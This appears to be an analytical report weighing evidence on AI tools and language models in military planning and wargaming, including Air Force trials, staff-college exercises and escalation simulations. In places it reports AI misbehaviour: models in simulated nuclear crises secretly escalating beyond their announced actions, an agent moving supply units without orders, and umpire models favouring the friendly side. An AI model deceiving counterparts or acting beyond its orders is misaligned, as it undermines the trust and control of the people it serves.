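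Weather, the subject of Claude's example from DASH 2, played a smaller part in DASH 3 because the simulation could not fully include it. People manually announced effects such as airfield closures and delays. The tools may therefore have had few chances to repeat the mistake with the infrared sensor.

It is also unclear what "viable and tactically valid" meant, because Henley doesn't explain who judged the plans, by what criteria, how many there were, or whether the judges knew which came from software. The wording suggests that the plans were judged on something close to validity, and the published figures don't show how they would have fared against an enemy trying to defeat them.

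Despite these reservations, DASH 3 is good evidence that a purpose-built program can beat tired people at short, unfamiliar problems when much of the difficulty is remembering many facts. Staffs do face such problems, but generating courses of action is only one of the thirteen battle management decisions, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The supply and alliance problems in a campaign plan are also hard to reduce to a spreadsheet of missile ranges.

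### Whether any of the tools were chatbots

Some of the DASH software included language models. The company Raft said in an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions that one of the two products it showed at a DASH event combined AI agents with "limited and large language models". The event's venue matches that of DASH 1, held in April 2025. Ohlund also said that LLMs not trained in military jargon might make errors, though his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3.

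None of this shows which model any tool used, or whether the 97 percent tool used one at all. Officials mostly talk about algorithms and code. A conventional program that runs through combinations of aircraft and weapons could also produce 6,000 solutions an hour. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, an article on DASH 1, contrasts the agents in that trial with public chatbots, which wait for a user's prompt. The DASH results therefore can't be credited to ChatGPT or Claude.

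The agents in the mission analysis trial at the Army's staff college ran on general-purpose models equivalent to GPT-4.1, with instructions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, the two students who used the agents spent one hour setting them up and one hour generating the products. The article lists no time for checking the result, while the schedule for the fourteen students who worked by hand included half an hour of rehearsal.

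The saving in labour was much bigger than the saving in time. Fourteen people working for five hours use 70 person-hours, and the pair used four. If four more officers had each spent five hours checking the AI brief, the total would still have been only 24. That would appeal to a headquarters short of people, as long as the checking is good enough.

### What checking costs

Suppose a tool writes 100 plans and 70 are valid. A reviewer accepts all the valid plans but misses one bad plan in five, so 6 of the 30 bad plans get through and about 8 percent of the 76 accepted plans are bad. If 97 of the 100 plans are valid, the same reviewer lets through 0.6 bad plans on average, or about 0.6 percent of the accepted plans.

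At 20 accepted plans an hour, the first tool puts a bad plan into action about every 40 minutes and the second about once in eight hours. The reviewer's skill matters too:

| Plans valid before review | Bad share of accepted plans if the reviewer misses 1 bad plan in 5 | If the reviewer misses half | With no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 18% | 35% | 52% |
| 70% | 8% | 18% | 30% |
| 97% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 3% |

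The 97 percent rate came from unclassified data that the company had tidied beforehand. If the rate fell to 70 percent on real data, a headquarters that had stopped checking plans might not find out until they started to fail. Staff may be tempted to stop checking once a tool has a good record, both because of automation bias and because the better tool's plans are safer unchecked than the worse tool's plans are after checking.

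The table also assumes that the reviewer catches or misses each error independently, which is unlikely with software. Ohlund said the company with 70 percent valid recommendations could have passed 90 percent by fixing a single algorithm, so one fault caused at least two thirds of its bad recommendations. A reviewer who recognises such a fault can reject every plan that contains it, but one who doesn't will miss it every time. Ten options then offer little protection, because all ten may share the fault, such as relying on an infrared sensor under cloud cover.

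Checking also uses up most of the time the software saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check each option, the ten options from DASH 2 would take 20 minutes to check. The human staff took 16 minutes to write three options, and checking those would take another six, for a total of 22. The software would save two minutes, although the commander would get ten checked options instead of three. Checking all 300 options for one problem would take ten hours.

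An officer who checks only the three highest-ranked options finishes in a little over six minutes, about three and a half times faster than the human staff. At that point, improving the ranking would help more than speeding up the software, because it would give the officer better plans to check, while running the software ten times faster would save only another seven seconds.

Programs can take over some of this work. A computer can apply a rule, such as that infrared weapons need a clear view of the target, to 6,000 options almost instantly, but somebody has to think of the rule first. Scale AI suggests the more radical solution of moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they set the intent and oversee the machine's logic. The company calls manual review of every data packet a "fatal bottleneck". Dropping that review is reasonable if errors are already rare or easy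 to correct. With a tool that is right 70 percent of the time, it would mean acting on a bad plan three times in ten.

For a campaign plan, checking would probably take an even larger share of the time. A battle manager can compare one weapon with one target in a couple of minutes, but transport officers would need far longer to test a month of port schedules. The order would therefore go out at about the same time whether a chatbot wrote the first draft in a minute or an hour.

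### The trials of 2026

The Air Force's later trials give some idea of how fast people work when they use the software and stay in charge. In May 2026 it combined tools for three of the decisions in an experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One set of tools suggested what could be done about a target, a second ranked the means, and a third added the supporting forces needed for a full course of action. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in the same time. Henley quotes him in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* but does not report what share of the results were valid.

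A five- or six-fold gain is large but far below 400-fold. DASH 1 reported a similar gain, seven-fold. These figures are more useful to a commander than the time a program takes to produce its output, because they describe crews at work. But they probably overstate the software's effect. Sochia's team had a week of practice between the two measurements, and the DASH 1 crews worked through a scenario without AI before trying a similar one with it. Having half the crews start with the software would separate its effect from that of practice.

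In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was still under way and described the early trends only in general terms. A Space Force officer led the crew in the next DASH, in July 2026. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software measured each run as it happened, both with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force therefore has the data for a proper comparison, but the account includes no figures for speed or validity.

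The July scenarios included logistics and rules of engagement that changed during play, and Ohlund wants future ones to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to what staffs do, but they would make "97 percent valid" harder to define, since judges may reasonably disagree about which plans are acceptable.

### Thunderforge and the 36 percent

Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning system for the US regional commands, is closer to the claim about chatbots than DASH is. It is meant for campaign planning and uses LLMs, some supplied by Microsoft, according to Scale AI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would automate many staff processes, help draft plans and run AI wargames of different courses of action.

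Much less evidence about its performance is public. The figure of 36 percent faster planning is best treated as a vendor's claim, since the company's advertisement includes no data and does not name the testers. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that runs the project, does not appear to have published its own evaluation. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper urging European governments to adopt such systems, describes them as "already proven" in American pilot projects but leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

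The overall time saving is also less than 36 percent if that figure covers only mission analysis, as in *Media Monitor*. If mission analysis takes a third of a staff's planning time, finishing it 36 percent faster shortens the whole process by 12 percent. That saves a little over a day on a ten-day planning effort, not counting any extra time spent checking what the agents wrote.

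## Exercises in which officers planned with a chatbot

Officers at several American military colleges have planned with chatbots since the 2024–25 academic year. Reports from the Army War College in Pennsylvania are mostly warnings, while those from the Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas are enthusiastic. People who had run or taken part in the exercises usually wrote the reports. No exercise had judges make a blind comparison of plans from staffs with and without a chatbot. Scale AI, which makes the Donovan system, says in its paper *Agentic Warfare* that such pilot projects have produced "too little comparative evidence", and it wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it.

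### Three exercises with Donovan

In late May 2025, the War College's wargamers used Donovan in a week-long classified game. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes three faults. When officers asked for movement times, Donovan gave estimates without calculating them. It reasoned poorly about maps, which made its movement tables less reliable still. It also lost earlier exchanges unless someone managed its memory. Officers could make up for these faults with a calculator, a map and a notebook, but then they would be doing much of the planning themselves. The Pentagon programme that paid for the licences did not let the government fund repairs, so Donovan did not improve.

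Wilcox and Pfaff do not say how often Donovan made these errors or how officers did on the same tasks. Billy Barry, Wilcox's co-author on the college's issue paper about the game, has some stake in chatbots' failings because he has presented his own digital wargame, based on "deterministic constraint processing", on the Army podcast The Convergence. But the captains of the 101st Airborne found similar timing errors in their own drafts, so the faults were probably real.

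In a game on 18 July 2025, a team from a course for theatre army staffs played a scenario about the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan, which ran GPT-4o, because of what earlier experiments had shown. The players turned to it as soon as they were allowed to, and one defended its plan with the words "The machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team's attachment to Donovan's flawed first recommendation nearly made it lose the game.

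They see two biases at work, automation bias and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. Anchoring can also happen without a machine. A team might have kept a bad plan from a confident colonel just as long, and Klein's experienced commanders also start from a single option. To separate the two biases, the organisers would have needed a second team that got the same flawed plan from a person. They would also need to know how long teams usually take to find their own mistakes, to judge whether this team's thirty minutes was slow.

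The cyber-attack exercise in which neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan took place on 1 July 2025, in a basic course for Army strategists. The lead facilitator said that students' policy proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news, so the omission may have had nothing to do with Donovan. The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, which suggests that they did not simply defer to it. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both July exercises anecdotal.

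Newer models and tools have reduced some of these faults. A chatbot that can run code or call a solver can calculate movement times instead of guessing them. Newer models can also take in more text at once. One staff-college trial used a model with a limit of a million tokens (pieces of text), enough for the orders, the manuals and the record of play.

Progress with maps is less clear. Students at the staff college worked around the problem by laying a lettered and numbered grid over the map, so that the model could refer to positions by square. The grid shows where a unit is, but not whether there is a river in the next square. Newer models also still overlook resources, as their omissions in MA-Bench show. The same fault misled the team in July.

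### Nine turns in three hours

On 12 November 2025, 32 officers at the staff college wargamed a campaign to restore access to the sea in the Indo-Pacific. They had spent three days developing their courses of action. Each turn, they entered their units' tasks and positions in a spreadsheet, and an AI agent on Vantage, an Army data platform, described the result, including losses, fuel and new intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), by two members of the college's faculty and four students, reports that the officers completed nine turns in under three hours. Teams working without AI completed one or two in the same time.

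The number of turns is the firmest result, although the article does not give the size of the other teams. The article also reports that the officers with AI identified 40 percent more risks and branches, but does not explain who counted them or how. If these officers played about five times as many turns and found 1.4 times as many risks, most of the extra turns turned up few new risks. Teams without AI might have found the same risks if they had had another afternoon. Senior observers judged the plans comparable to those of an experienced theatre headquarters, but the article does not describe their criteria.

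In the sixth turn, the agent predicted that a staging base would run short of fuel, which the supply officers had not yet seen. This is a better argument for the tool than the number of turns, because it is a specific problem that the staff could check.

The officers also had to correct the agent repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvos, adjusted optimistic estimates of losses and stopped supply units from moving without orders. They usually had 60 to 90 seconds to discuss a result of 800 to 1,200 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need three to five minutes to read it. Sixteen officers can divide the text, but then few of them see how its parts fit together.

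The article equates the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones because the agent ran hundreds of probabilistic repetitions within each turn. These repetitions show how much luck could change the result, but not what a different opponent would have done. Any error in the model or its missile tables affects all of them.

Weist and Kepley, who ran the staff college's mission analysis trial, also tried a model as an umpire. They and their colleague Musgrove report in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal, that its results consistently favoured friendly forces when it received a detailed description of every friendly action. A second agent that received only the main effort and key tasks gave results they found more realistic. The November organisers had called detailed, structured entries essential, so the advice from the two trials conflicts. In both trials, the model's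 results at times favoured the side using it, which would make a staff's plan look better than it is.

In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. In the model's result, the friendly force kept 75 percent of its strength and the enemy kept 40 percent. The staff thought this far too optimistic until the model listed the air support and artillery it had included. The officers had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect. They then ran the turn again with weaker support.

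| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and colleagues conclude that the model's original logic was sound. The figures change in the expected direction, so the model was probably using its inputs. But all the figures come from the same model, and the article reports only one result for each case, so a gap of five points may be chance. The reruns cannot show that a real battalion would keep 75 percent of its strength. They did lead the officers to notice an assumption they had missed, which is useful even if the percentages are wrong.

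An Army War College exercise came closer to a direct comparison of plans. A reply posted under War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that an international student had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team. The outputs were "broadly similar", though they differed in emphasis and varied greatly in detail. The reply does not say who made the comparison or whether the two plans shared any mistakes.

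### Where officers turned to the tool

One staff group at the staff college had no intelligence officer, so its students used the commercial version of Claude. In their exercise, they received 40 reports, one after another, and had to identify which of five courses of action the enemy was following. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026), an article in the *Field Artillery Professional Bulletin*, describes how Claude used a running memory and instruction files that the students had written to relate each report to the earlier ones. It finally gave one course of action a probability of 60 to 65 percent and another 30 to 35 percent.

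The students thought Claude gave too little weight to the enemy's heavy bridging equipment, which pointed towards the second option. They left its assessment unchanged and used it as a contrary opinion. Noll, a student in the group, and McConnell, a professor at the college, say that arguing with Claude deepened the students' understanding, but they had no comparison group and gave no test. The article also does not report which course of action the enemy was following, so readers cannot tell whether the students or Claude judged the bridging equipment better.

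The Marine Corps' Command and Staff College gave a few students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) used surveys and the vendor's usage records to track when the students used it. The students used it most in mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but they may have been the students who were good at using it or liked it. Chapa and Cantu write that success did not depend on flawless plans. Their data therefore show what officers found useful but provide little evidence of whether the model improved their work.

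Students were also more eager to use the model outside their own specialty. An artillery officer acting as a supply planner, for example, used it for the basics of supply. He had the most to learn in that field, but he was also less likely than a supply officer to notice a wrong fuel figure. Students in small groups often preferred to ask one another, which may be safer if someone in the group knows the answer.

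### How readily officers follow wrong advice

Controlled experiments with military personnel are more reassuring than the War College anecdotes, but they test much simpler decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets had at most ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wings and tails. They usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, had done the same task in 2022.

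In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent, according to the study's statistical model. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent, but the difference in switching remained after the researchers allowed for this.

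Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Since only about half the trials had correct advice, this would mean that people rejected it nearly nine times in ten. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch, which makes it weak evidence that the cadets distrusted AI. Cadets are also not experienced staff officers, and Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

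The larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of an AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might be hurt. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the study, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that it found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns against relying on a single study.

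Medical research shows how this could change once people trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right for the first ten, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent, and the least experienced radiologists' from 80 to 20 percent.

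A staff that has used a chatbot for months, mostly with good results, is closer to the radiologists' position than to the cadets'. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better chatbot might therefore make fewer mistakes but leave its users less likely to catch them.

Judging a plan also takes more than accepting or rejecting one piece of advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, points out that users must decide whether the AI has taken a suitable approach. It found that prompts designed to make people think critically changed how they evaluated an AI's plan. A staff could try something similar by asking officers to name the plan's weakest assumption before they read its recommendation.

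Such prompts may do little to help people notice options that the plan leaves out. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander gives too much weight to one visible option, from cases in which "options never appear at all". The cadets always saw the aircraft and had two possible answers, whereas nothing on the page in the cyber-attack exercise prompted anyone to think of Taiwan.

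### Whether a model can have an idea without precedent

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude more broadly from Taiwan's absence that generative models, by design, cannot reach an idea without precedent, however they are prompted. Such models learn patterns from existing material. Command, they argue, requires abductive reasoning, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem that nobody has met before, rather than inductive reasoning, which predicts from earlier observations. They note that the historian Lawrence Freedman found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War.

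Taiwan is a poor example for this argument. It comes up constantly in writing about conflict between the United States and China, so Donovan only had to recall it when the scenario left it out. The students missed it too, although by Wilcox and Metcalf's account they can reason abductively. One omission by GPT-4o is also weak evidence about the limits of all such models.

A model can also combine what it learns from existing text in ways nobody has tried, which weakens the argument from design. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, so those proofs could not have been in their training text.

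War plans can't be checked the way a formal proof can. A computer can verify each step of a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures. Suppose a model recommends that a brigade leave a ford open and trap the enemy's vehicles in the marsh behind it. A program can test whether the guns have the range, and a wargame can test the plan against an imagined enemy, but neither can show whether the real enemy will cross the ford. The commander would have to rely on his own judgment, which comes largely from precedent.

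Mathematical problems also include all the relevant information, whereas the students in the crisis exercise had to notice what the scenario left out. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of that skill. Wilcox and Metcalf may therefore be right to worry about unprecedented situations, even though the limit they describe does not follow from how the models work. Organisers could test the worry by omitting an important consideration from several new scenarios and counting how often chatbots and human staffs each raise it.

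Another article in War on the Rocks raises nearly the opposite concern, that advanced AI will produce strategies so creative that commanders cannot understand the reasoning behind them. Commanders would have plenty of new ideas, but their staffs could not explain or adapt the plans.

### What the staff learns by planning

Wilcox and Pfaff quote General Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and infer that if planning benefits the people who do it, removing them from important parts of it will reduce that benefit. At the bridge, the officer who calculated the reserve's 130-minute journey knows that 30 minutes are for getting moving and the other 100 depend on traffic. If the road clears on Tuesday, he can quickly work out that the reserve might now arrive in time. An officer who had only read "130 minutes" in a chatbot's draft would have to redo the calculation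 from the beginning.

The staff also learns things that never reach the written order, such as why it rejected a course of action or which battalion commander doubted the timings. A chatbot could record its reasons, but somebody would have to find the relevant passage during the battle. Wilcox and Metcalf describe staff officers as "owning" a problem as if its outcome affected them personally. They advise officers to stop using the tool whenever it begins to erode their understanding of the plan, but this may be hard because people who misunderstand a plan usually don't know it.

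Some staff work, however, such as repeatedly copying grid references into slides, teaches officers very little about the plan. If a chatbot takes over that work, the staff can use the time to question the plan, rehearse it and play more turns against a thinking enemy. Officers could understand the plan better if they spent half the time saved looking for its faults.

Tedious planning tasks often involve useful thinking. Calculating march times is tedious, but it is also how an officer discovers that the reserve will reach the ford too late. A headquarters may not get to use the time a chatbot saves for better planning, since the commander may want the order sooner. It is still unknown whether officers who plan with a chatbot understand their plans better or worse. None of these exercises tested this by taking the chatbot away and then changing the situation.

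Over a longer period, planning with chatbots could weaken officers' training. The reply under War Room's podcast raises this concern about people who rely increasingly on AI but still have to develop military judgment. A captain who has never done a mission analysis by hand may, fifteen years later, be a colonel who has to check a chatbot's. Even if chatbots become better planners than captains, staff colleges would have a good reason to make students work through the problem themselves before showing them the chatbot's answer.

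## Wargames in which models take the place of human players

A staff can ask a chatbot to play the enemy as well as write the plan. Researchers have run hundreds of wargames in which language models made all the decisions. If a model played the enemy well, a staff could test a plan against it many times overnight, at little cost. But a wargame tests a plan only if the opponent does what a real enemy might do, and a model can fluently justify moves that no enemy general would make.

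### Writing, playing and judging

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, three planners at the German armed forces' defence planning office, describes a small wargame that uses GPT-3.5 Turbo. A human player defends the Baltic states for ten rounds, using up to three cards a round for moves such as deploying troops or opening talks. The model writes new cards, plays the attacker, advises the defender and explains the rules. It also reports the attacker's moves in the style of a local journalist, so the player might read about a power cut without learning who caused it.

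The new cards were useful, although the designers checked them and adjusted some before play. The attacker was disappointing because it favoured military and aggressive moves even when the situation or its instructions called for subtler ones, though Weller and colleagues suspect that the game's rules encouraged this. They had preferred GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 partly because it had fewer restrictions on military questions. A vendor's safety rules can therefore affect how the enemy in an exercise behaves.

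These jobs need different kinds of proof. An expert can read a scenario and correct it before the game, so a bad draft only wastes time. Designers can test a model as umpire by giving it engagements with known results and checking whether it favours one side, as the models at the Army's staff college did. A player is harder to test because there is no correct move to compare with. To show that a model plays a particular enemy well, someone would have to compare its choices with that enemy's real decisions, or with the choices of people who know the enemy well, in situations that were not in its training data.

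### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each game, one model played all eight nations, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences for all eight.

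All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game started from peace. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study that gives some reason to think they would have, since it found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

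*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing comparison between models and human players. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. In the game, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan, and each team decides when the ships may fire and how they may use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the team must respond to what China does next. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, each writing out a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then their decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

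For 16 of the game's 21 possible actions, the study found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is weaker than showing that the rates were equal. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets. These results are more mixed than Payne, who later ran simulated nuclear crises, suggests in citing the study as evidence that models are much more aggressive than experts.

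Unlike a real team, the imaginary advisers kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony" in their discussions. The researchers also changed the advisers' backgrounds and characters, but even making them all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to play a particular enemy.

### What happened when researchers changed the game

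Later experiments changed the instructions, the rules and the models. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral 7B. They lowered its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. In separate runs at the original temperature, they asked the model to think privately before acting, either about balancing its aims against unwanted enemy reactions or about ways to de-escalate. These requests added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

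| Set-up (ten games each) | Average escalation score per nation |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Thinking about aims and risks | 4.61 |
| Thinking about de-escalation | 2.76 |

With the original prompt, the eight nations together took about two nuclear actions in every three games; with the de-escalation prompt, they took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature, because users can easily control escalation. That is a fair answer to the worry that a chatbot will give reckless advice, but the result is more troubling for anyone who needs a realistic enemy. A sentence or two in the prompt more than halved the enemy's aggression, and the experiment does not show which version is closer to a real one. The study also did not measure whether the calmer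 nations achieved their aims.

A model's choices can also vary when the prompt stays the same. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) compared the free-form recommendations that each of five models gave for the same crisis. The answers differed far more than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. All the models were more consistent when they had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses made sense. Some variety is welcome in an opponent because real commanders differ, but random variation in one model's output may not resemble the differences between commanders.

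In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

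At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, which a rule that simulates accidents raised to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. The models also deceived each other. When Claude chose an action in the middle or upper part of the scale, it went further than it had announced at least 60 percent of the time.

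The rules explain part of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side won when it was five points ahead. A model that conceded while its opponent advanced would usually lose ground, so refusing to concede was often sensible. Some attackers were also told that the opportunity might not come again. The 95 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would recommend nuclear weapons in a game whose scoring included deaths.

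The rules do not explain why the models behaved so differently from one another. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won three quarters of those games. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

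*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and could propose any move instead of picking from a list. When the models set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red had received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than from the models' character. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell which differences from Payne's game mattered.

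The enemy in a military wargame almost always has an objective, such as taking a bridge, so tests of plans resemble the version of League and Dawson's game that escalated. For a brigade, the equivalent of turning to nuclear weapons might be an enemy that attacks at once with everything it has, when a real commander would wait for more artillery.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with American students in four simulations, including a crisis over Taiwan and a dispute over Greenland. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. The models received the same briefings and options. Their choices matched the students' between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second.

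Since each list had three to six options, a player choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models predicted the students' choices little or no better than chance. However, only one group of students played each role, so it is unclear how often a second group would have agreed with the first. The human players were also students rather than officers or diplomats.

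### Which of the early findings held

The finding that models escalate has only partly held up. Newer models can still use nuclear weapons, but the instructions, the scoring and the enemy's objective affect how often they do. In Solopova's simulations, the students also chose more severe actions in the second round, so rising tension during a game does not by itself show that a player is faulty.

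The evidence that small changes in a game can change a model's behaviour is stronger, because it comes from several kinds of experiment. Changing the temperature, a sentence in the prompt or the stated objective had large effects, and a deadline may have had one too. Differences between models have also persisted. A staff that tests a plan against GPT-5.2 may therefore reach a different conclusion from one that uses Claude, and neither would know which model behaved more like the enemy.

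Newer models partly repeat the "farcical harmony" of 2024. Solopova and colleagues found that all six models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about how to defeat an adversary. Payne's models, however, lied and exploited one another's reputations. Models seem able to think like adversaries when a game clearly rewards it, but less inclined to otherwise.

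The finding about characters has some indirect support. Payne gave one side a cautious, deliberate president and the other an unpredictable party leader who took risks. The models used these descriptions in their reasoning, and Gemini's output included boasts about the unpredictability its briefing had assigned it. But each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. Nobody seems to have repeated the pacifist and sociopath test with current models, although doing so would be cheap.

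The mistakes are not all in the same direction, so a staff can't simply adjust for them. An opponent that is too aggressive leads the staff to guard against attacks that will not come, perhaps by keeping too large a reserve. One that is too cooperative or passive is more dangerous, because it makes a weak plan look strong.

### Why a thousand games are not a thousand opponents

Suppose the brigade in the river-crossing example wants to know how likely the enemy is to try the ford, and that 40 percent of the commanders it might face would try it. The model playing the enemy usually chooses the bridge and tries the ford in only 5 percent of games. After 1,000 games, the staff has an estimate of about 5 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. That accurately describes how the model plays, but it is 35 points too low for the enemy. Another 9,000 games would shrink the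 margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *n* games come from the same opponent, they contain about as much information about opponents in general as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

games against different opponents. Here *r* is the correlation between games with the same opponent. It is 0 if they are no more alike than games with different opponents, and 1 if the same opponent always produces the same result. If *r* is 0.2, then 1,000 games with one opponent are worth about five games with different ones. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the model is a typical member of the group of commanders the brigade might face.

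One of Payne's scenarios, a test of an alliance, shows how much the choice of models can matter. Claude and Gemini escalated rapidly to threats of all-out nuclear attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude played for 19 turns and stopped at a lower level of escalation. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Someone who had run only GPT-5.2 against itself, even many times, might have concluded that the crisis was fairly safe. Each pairing seems to have played this scenario only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

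Using several models helps, but less than using the same number of unrelated people would. The models in Solopova's study agreed with one another slightly more than they agreed with the students, probably because they learned from similar text. When a single model plays every nation, nations that should surprise one another all act alike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a later study of legal risk and regional bias, still used this design, with one model playing all six nations in each of its 90 simulations.

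Running many games is more useful for finding faults in a plan than for estimating probabilities. In the example, the biased model still tries the ford about 50 times in 1,000 games. One such game is enough to show the staff that its reserve would arrive too late, provided the march times are right. Whether real enemies would try the ford 5 or 40 percent of the time matters less, since the staff can move the reserve in either case. But if the model never tries the ford, the problem will stay hidden however many games are run, and a long run of victories could make the staff overconfident.

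### What the Air Force wants, and what critics say

The US Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said in a talk on 30 November that the tools for exploring American courses of action "apply equally well on the ‘red’ side", meaning the enemy's (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). A year earlier, the Air Force had asked companies for systems in which AI agents could represent every entity in a game and play against people, alongside them or against each other. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has a related project, GenWar, which combines language models with physics-based military simulations.

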